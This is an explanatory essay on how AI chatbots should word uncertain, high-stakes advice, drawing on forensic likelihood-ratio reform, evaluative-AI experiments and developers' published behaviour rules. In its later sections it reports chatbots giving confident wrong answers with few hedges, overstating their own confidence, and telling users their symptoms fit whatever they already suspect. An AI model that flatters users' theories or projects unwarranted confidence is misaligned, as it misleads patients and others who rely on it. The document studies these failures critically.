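All of these systems give an answer and then try to show how much the reader should trust it. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. The user considers several hypotheses, and the system lists the evidence for and against each one without recommending any. Its role is much like that of a forensic examiner who reports on the finding and leaves the conclusion to the jury.

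The usual measure for this evidence is closely related to the likelihood ratio. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it from the work of I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis) ÷ P(finding | alternative)]

With logarithms to base 10, a likelihood ratio of 100 has a weight of 2, a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0 and a ratio of 1/10 has a weight of −1. Evidence for a hypothesis is therefore positive and evidence against it negative. Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

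log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

In an example from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without it. The fever therefore has a weight of log 2, or about 0.3, however common flu is.

If several findings are independent, a user can add up their weights, which is easier than multiplying ratios. If they aren't, adding the weights repeats Melnikoff's mistake of treating the figures for head and pubic hair as independent. When the alternative covers several diseases, such as "influenza or pneumonia", the weight also depends on some prior probabilities, as the likelihood ratio did in the example of the housemate's shoe.

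### The comparison with recommendations

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the closest thing to a test of likelihood-ratio reporting by an AI system. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and had help from a simple statistical model that was right about six houses and wrong about six.

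One group saw the model's prediction and each fact's weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. The third saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
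| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Seeing the evidence for every price made people more sceptical of the model, but also better at telling when it was right. Those who saw a prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a difference of 8 points. Those who saw the evidence for all three prices agreed with the model 76% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of about 22 points. They took no longer to do the task. In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, participants who saw all the evidence used it more often and noticed when two prices had similar support.

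The advantage of showing the full evidence depends on how often the model is wrong. People shown the full evidence agreed with wrong predictions about 21 points less often than people shown a recommendation, but they also disagreed with right ones about 7 points more often. If those rates held, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, the two displays would give equal accuracy with a model that was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate model, people would do better with the recommendation. Some people who reject a wrong prediction choose another wrong price, so the break-even point is probably lower.

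All three average Brier scores are also worse than 0.25, the score for always giving 50% confidence. The evidence display improved people's confidence but did not make it well calibrated.

Le and colleagues found one failure that changing the display probably wouldn't fix. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. A likelihood ratio from a wrong model misleads careful readers at least as much as careless ones, so an evaluative system needs the same tests on cases with known answers as any other system.

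House prices are also an easy subject for this method. The researchers balanced their data so that each price band was equally common, so participants could ignore prior odds without making an error. The possible answers to a medical question are rarely equally likely at the outset. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues watched ten machine-learning practitioners use a similar tool, most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, which patients would presumably find harder.

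Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) also built a medical version, described in *Visual Evaluative AI*. A user uploads a close-up photograph of a skin lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool marks the features that count for and against it. The version with the weights classified test images about as well as a standard neural network. Nobody had yet tested whether doctors or patients make better decisions with it.

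### How these readers compare with mock jurors

Mock jurors gave forensic evidence much less weight than the expert's figures justified, whereas people who read AI answers usually seem to trust them too much. This is partly because researchers used different standards. Jury researchers compared people's judgments with a likelihood ratio that could be as high as a million, while AI researchers compared people's trust with the accuracy of a set of answers, often 40% to 50% of which were wrong. Someone who moderately trusted every source would look too sceptical in a jury experiment and too trusting in an AI one.

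People also underuse AI advice. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 puzzle solvers that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Copying every prediction should have given them roughly that score, but they reached only 50%. In the house price experiment, the group that saw predictions accepted most of the wrong ones and rejected 18% of the right ones. The more consistent problem is that people can't tell strong answers from weak ones, much as jurors responded almost identically to ratios of 5,500 and 5.5 million.

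"I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence in AI answers, and forensic examiners who admitted that they might be wrong also lost some of their influence. Switching from "identified" to "consistent with" in testimony did not change verdicts, but that is a smaller change than admitting doubt, so these results don't show that wording matters more in AI answers than in testimony. The results for confident wording are similar in both settings. Adding a claim of certainty to a plain fingerprint match made little difference, and people already rely on a plain AI answer as much as on one with a claim of certainty.

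Information about errors has worked better in jury experiments, where people sharply discounted a very large likelihood ratio once they read that examiners were only 63% accurate. The AI experiments mostly tested statements of the system's confidence in a particular answer instead. A number such as "85% confident" is the system's own estimate, not a test result showing how often such answers have been right.

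Unlike mock jurors, participants in the AI experiments usually judged several answers and sometimes could use a search engine. Both groups rarely had anything at stake beyond a small payment, and the participants in the AI experiments couldn't ask a follow-up question.

None of the AI experiments measured an effective likelihood ratio or looked for the weak-evidence effect. A suitable experiment would have an AI system report a moderately strong test result for a rare disease, because a reader who ignored the prior odds would then be badly wrong.

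## How an AI system should word high-stakes advice

The reformers wrote their rules for expert witnesses in court, where a jury weighs the rest of the evidence and a lawyer can question the expert. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test has neither, so some lessons of forensic reform apply to AI advice better than others.

### How far the parallel holds

A forensic examiner leaves the prior odds to the jury because the jury has heard the other evidence. A patient asking an AI system for medical advice knows her symptoms and family history, and may already have typed them in, but she probably doesn't know how common the disease is among people like her. The system is more likely to have that information. The patient also usually wants to know the probability that she is ill, which is the kind of figure an examiner has to withhold. Lund and Iyer insist that jurors must judge an expert's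 opinion for themselves, but they accept that someone who has all the relevant information can logically go straight to a final probability.

The case for reporting only a likelihood ratio is therefore much weaker outside court, but the system should still show which prior odds it used. If the patient takes an unexplained "80%" to her doctor, the doctor may count her family history a second time, just as jurors can count a weak alibi twice.

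Mistakes also have different consequences in court and in medical advice. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, and the FBI's hair review looked for statements that were too strong. Medical advice can harm a patient whether it overstates or understates the evidence. For example, a chatbot that understates the signs of a stroke may persuade a patient to stay at home. AI developers therefore have less reason to fall back on phrases such as "cannot exclude", which reduced convictions in an experiment but also hid most of the strength of the evidence.

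A chatbot's advice faces neither cross-examination nor an opposing expert. The lack of an opposing expert probably matters more, since cross-examination seldom changed mock jurors' minds. Asking the same system to check its own answer is a poor substitute. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper about generative AI in science, argues that a system that grades its own output adds no evidence unless it consults independent information. The system therefore needs to state the limits of its answer in the answer itself, since nobody else is likely to point them out.

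Two other differences make reform easier. Developers can test an AI system on thousands of questions with known answers, so they have less excuse than forensic laboratories for not knowing its error rates. They can also change its wording for every user at once, whereas the FBI's hair examiners went on exceeding recommended limits in their testimony for years. Because a bad phrase can spread just as fast, developers should first try out a new wording on a sample of users and check what those users think it means. Few people did this for "consistent with" before judges began to recommend it.

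### Four answers about one test result

Suppose a patient's blood test comes back high, as it does for 80% of people who have a certain disease and 10% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio is 8. If one in 100 people like her has the disease, her prior odds are 1 to 99 and her posterior odds are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. If her doctor ordered the test because of symptoms, and one in three people with those symptoms has the disease, her prior odds are 1 to 2 and her posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

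A chatbot could tell a patient that her result is "consistent with the disease", but the result is also consistent with not having the disease. The chatbot could truthfully say the same sentence whether the base rate made her chance of being ill 7.5% or 80%. Mock jurors who heard "consistent with" convicted as often as those who heard a firm identification.

"I am 90% confident that you have the disease" is more definite, but it is wrong in both cases. It would be right only if just over half of people like her had the disease. A system could reach this figure by confusing the chance that she has the disease with the share of people without the disease whose test is not high, which is 90%. She might also misunderstand the figure, since chatbot users disagree about what a confidence percentage measures.

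The bare ratio, "this result is eight times more common in people with the disease", is correct at either base rate, but she has to supply the base rate and do the calculation. If she commits the prosecutor's fallacy and reads the ratio as 8-to-1 odds that she is ill, she will put her chance at 89%, almost the same mistake as the 90%.

A fuller answer could go like this:

"This result makes the disease more likely, but you probably don't have it. About 80% of people with the disease get a result like this, and so do about 10% of people without it. I'm assuming that about 1 in 100 people like you has the disease, because you haven't mentioned any symptoms. Out of 1,000 such people, about 107 would get this result, and 8 of those would have the disease. If you do have symptoms, your chance could be much higher, so it would help to know about them. A second, different test would also help."

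The advantage of this answer is that the patient can correct it. She can't check a likelihood ratio, but she knows whether she has symptoms. If she does, she can see that the estimate doesn't apply to her.

It can also be wrong in more ways, because it needs figures that may not exist for people like her. The 1 in 100 figure depends on the choice of reference population, which is as debatable here as it was for the shoe mark. If the true base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, her chance of being ill is between about 4% and 14%, and the system should give that range. Here the range would hardly change the advice, since a second test makes sense at both 4% and 14%.

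### Counting one study three times

The same arithmetic applies when a system searches for research. Suppose the claim that a medicine causes hair loss starts with a probability of 1 in 100. A study that supports it with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability to about 7.5%. If the system finds three web pages that all report this study and mistakenly counts them as three studies, it multiplies 8 × 8 × 8 to get a likelihood ratio of 512. The posterior odds then become 512 to 99, a probability of about 84%.

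Kamitani and Shirakawa add that beyond a certain point, more results from the same source hardly strengthen the evidence. The same problem arises in a patient's records when a doctor's letter and a hospital summary both repeat one blood test. An AI system should therefore count original sources rather than pages and say, for example, "three sites report this, but they all rely on one trial".

### Rules for wording an answer

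The fuller answer about the blood test follows several rules that the forensic evidence supports, though each has a cost.

An AI system should name the rival explanation, because a finding can only favour one explanation over another. When people guessed house prices, seeing the evidence for every price also made them better at telling when the model was right. But a court usually has two competing accounts, while a headache has dozens of possible causes. A full list would bury the useful ones and might frighten people, who tend to read "possible" as more probable when the condition is serious. A sensible compromise is to name the most likely alternative and any dangerous one the patient could still act on.

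It should also keep the evidence separate from the base rate, because the same blood test result means 7.5% for one patient and 80% for another. But many people find prior odds confusing, and a video explaining how to use a likelihood ratio barely helped mock jurors. That is a good reason not to make users do the calculation, but a weaker reason not to tell them "I'm assuming you have no symptoms", which they can understand without knowing Bayes' rule.

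Pairing words with numbers helps because words can cover a wide range of meanings. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers tended to prefer words for uncertainty while listeners preferred numbers. They also warn that numbers can imply precision a machine doesn't have and confuse people who are bad at arithmetic. Models' confidence figures are often too high, and people who were shown them became more overconfident.

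A figure that researchers have counted, such as the 10% of healthy people with a high result, deserves more trust than one the model has produced about itself. Rounding also helps because listeners generally take round numbers as approximate, so "fewer than one in ten" describes the patient's chance better than "7.48%".

An AI system should never use "weak support" on its own, because most mock jurors took the phrase as evidence against the hypothesis it supported. A replacement such as "slightly more likely" could make patients worry about a trivial finding. Adding the size of the effect ("from about 1 in 100 to 2 in 100") addresses both risks.

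The jury experiments most strongly support citing an AI system's tested accuracy on the kind of question at hand. When the error rate was high, people discounted even an enormous likelihood ratio, as they should have. Lund and Iyer imagine two experts who make the same statement. One has passed many realistic tests without a mistake, and the other has taken only a few and made several errors. The first expert's opinion deserves more weight, but the wording doesn't show that.

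A single accuracy figure can mislead if it comes from an exam or averages over easy and hard questions, so the system should say what the test covered. If nobody has tested the system on questions like the one being asked, it should say so instead of citing a score from other questions.

For the same reason, it should not offer general experience as proof. Lund and Iyer argue that an expert's confidence, scientific prestige and years of study don't indicate how much weight an opinion deserves. A user can't work out a system's error rate from the amount of training it has had. Training does matter, and a system that had never processed a scan would presumably read one badly, but if the training worked, test results will show it.

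### When the answer would have been the same either way

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. It was in fact responding to unconscious movements by the person asking the question. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the horse to illustrate a general point about convincing results, which they express as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(looks convincing | true) ÷ P(looks convincing | false)

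A fluent model's true answers nearly always look convincing, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the ratio depends almost entirely on how often false answers look convincing. If they do so just as often, the ratio is 1 and a convincing appearance is no evidence that an answer is true. Better prose doesn't help, because it makes false answers more convincing too.

A March 2025 test described by Ulmer and colleagues shows that a confident tone can be very weak evidence that an answer is right. The Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The likelihood ratio for an unhedged answer was therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1.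 Current models are much more accurate, but developers can easily repeat the calculation for any model.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. In an illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa, a true result looks convincing 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, a ratio of 45. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one convincing false result rises to about 33%, so the ratio falls to about 3. Rephrasing a question until a chatbot gives a satisfying answer weakens that answer as evidence in a similar way.

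The biggest worry with an AI adviser is that it will agree with whatever the user already suspects. If a chatbot tells everyone who suspects a thyroid problem that their symptoms fit one, its answer is no evidence that any of them has one. A developer can check for this by running the same case with and without the user's theory, and by including cases where the disease is absent.

A system can have good reason to give everyone the same advice. It might tell everyone with a changing mole to see a doctor, because missing a cancer is much worse than wasting an appointment. But a patient may take the recommendation as a sign that her mole looks cancerous. The system can prevent this by adding "I'd tell anyone with a changing mole to get it checked", but she may then dismiss the advice as routine and not go. The system should therefore also explain that everyone gets this advice because a photograph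 can't rule out cancer and early treatment works better.

### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. By default, the models were to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them.

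That default partly conflicts with pairing words and numbers. It covered the model's uncertainty about its own answer, and there is strong evidence against trusting the percentages a model gives for that. The share of healthy people who get a high test result is a fact about the world, and OpenAI recommended round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities elsewhere in the same guidance.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points if confident and 9 if hedged, while a wrong answer loses 10 points if confident and 1 if hedged. The model should then hedge unless it is more than 90% sure. If a confident wrong answer loses only 2 points, the model should hedge unless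 it is more than 50% sure. Both scoring systems fit OpenAI's ranking, so for high-stakes advice somebody has to decide how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to be "calibrated", which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has. The document also calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" and counts creating false impressions with technically true statements as deception. A chatbot that told a patient with a 7.5% chance of disease that her result was "consistent with" the disease, to sound cautious, would come close to breaking the rules against vagueness and deception.

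The table compares the candidate rules with what the two companies wrote about honesty and uncertainty.

| Candidate rule | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the rival explanation | Often explore alternatives before hedging | Offer balanced perspectives where relevant |
| Separate evidence from base rate | State assumptions | No specific rule |
| Pair words with numbers | Words by default for the model's own uncertainty | No specific rule |
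| Never leave "weak support" alone | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Cite tested accuracy | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Don't offer experience as proof | No specific rule | Avoid misleading implications |
| Say when the answer would be the same either way | Don't withhold facts that would change the user's understanding | Volunteer information the user would want |

The companies' principles would support most of these rules but leave the model to work out the details. The most important gap is data on tested accuracy. A model can't report how often it is right about skin rashes unless its developer has measured this and given it the result.

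OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October it announced a reorganisation around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The company also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

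Written rules also aren't always followed, as the FBI's experience with hair testimony suggests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover the whole document, so compliance with its advice on uncertainty could be better or worse. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of 16 models from six developers, found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI also classed its 2025 advice on uncertainty as a "guideline", the lowest level of authority. A company that built a legal chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore instruct it to give percentages or to hedge less.

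### Whether people will put up with qualifications

If users find qualifications irritating, they may turn to bolder answers from another chatbot or a confident stranger on social media, and end up worse informed. OpenAI's release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback.

Part of this complaint supports the rules above. A standard warning such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" doesn't help anyone spot a wrong answer, so developers lose little by cutting it. OpenAI's own 2025 criterion is a good test for what to keep, since a qualification is worth the space if it could change what the user does. The sentence about symptoms meets that test, because symptoms could raise the patient's chance of disease from 7.5% to 80%.

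Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them spot the wrong ones, so a long, careful answer could make things worse. The answer about the blood test can be shorter: "You probably don't have it. Fewer than one in ten people with this result and no symptoms do. If you have symptoms, tell me, because that could change the answer completely." This leaves out how strong the evidence is, but the system can explain that if she asks. Even this is too long in an emergency. Someone with crushing chest pain should first read that they need to call an ambulance. Anthropic also says that a person facing a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work, so it wants Claude to gently find out what they want to know.

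Qualifications can also make people reject good advice, and the house price experiment suggests that this problem grows as systems improve. If tests show that a system is right 99% of the time about a common drug interaction, it should therefore state the interaction plainly.

Bold sources may not win in the long run. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in hedged statements held up better. But a bold source keeps its reputation if the people it misleads never find out. Developers could counter this by publishing error rates for each kind of question, measured the same way for every system, so that users could compare chatbots by accuracy and not just by how sure they sound.
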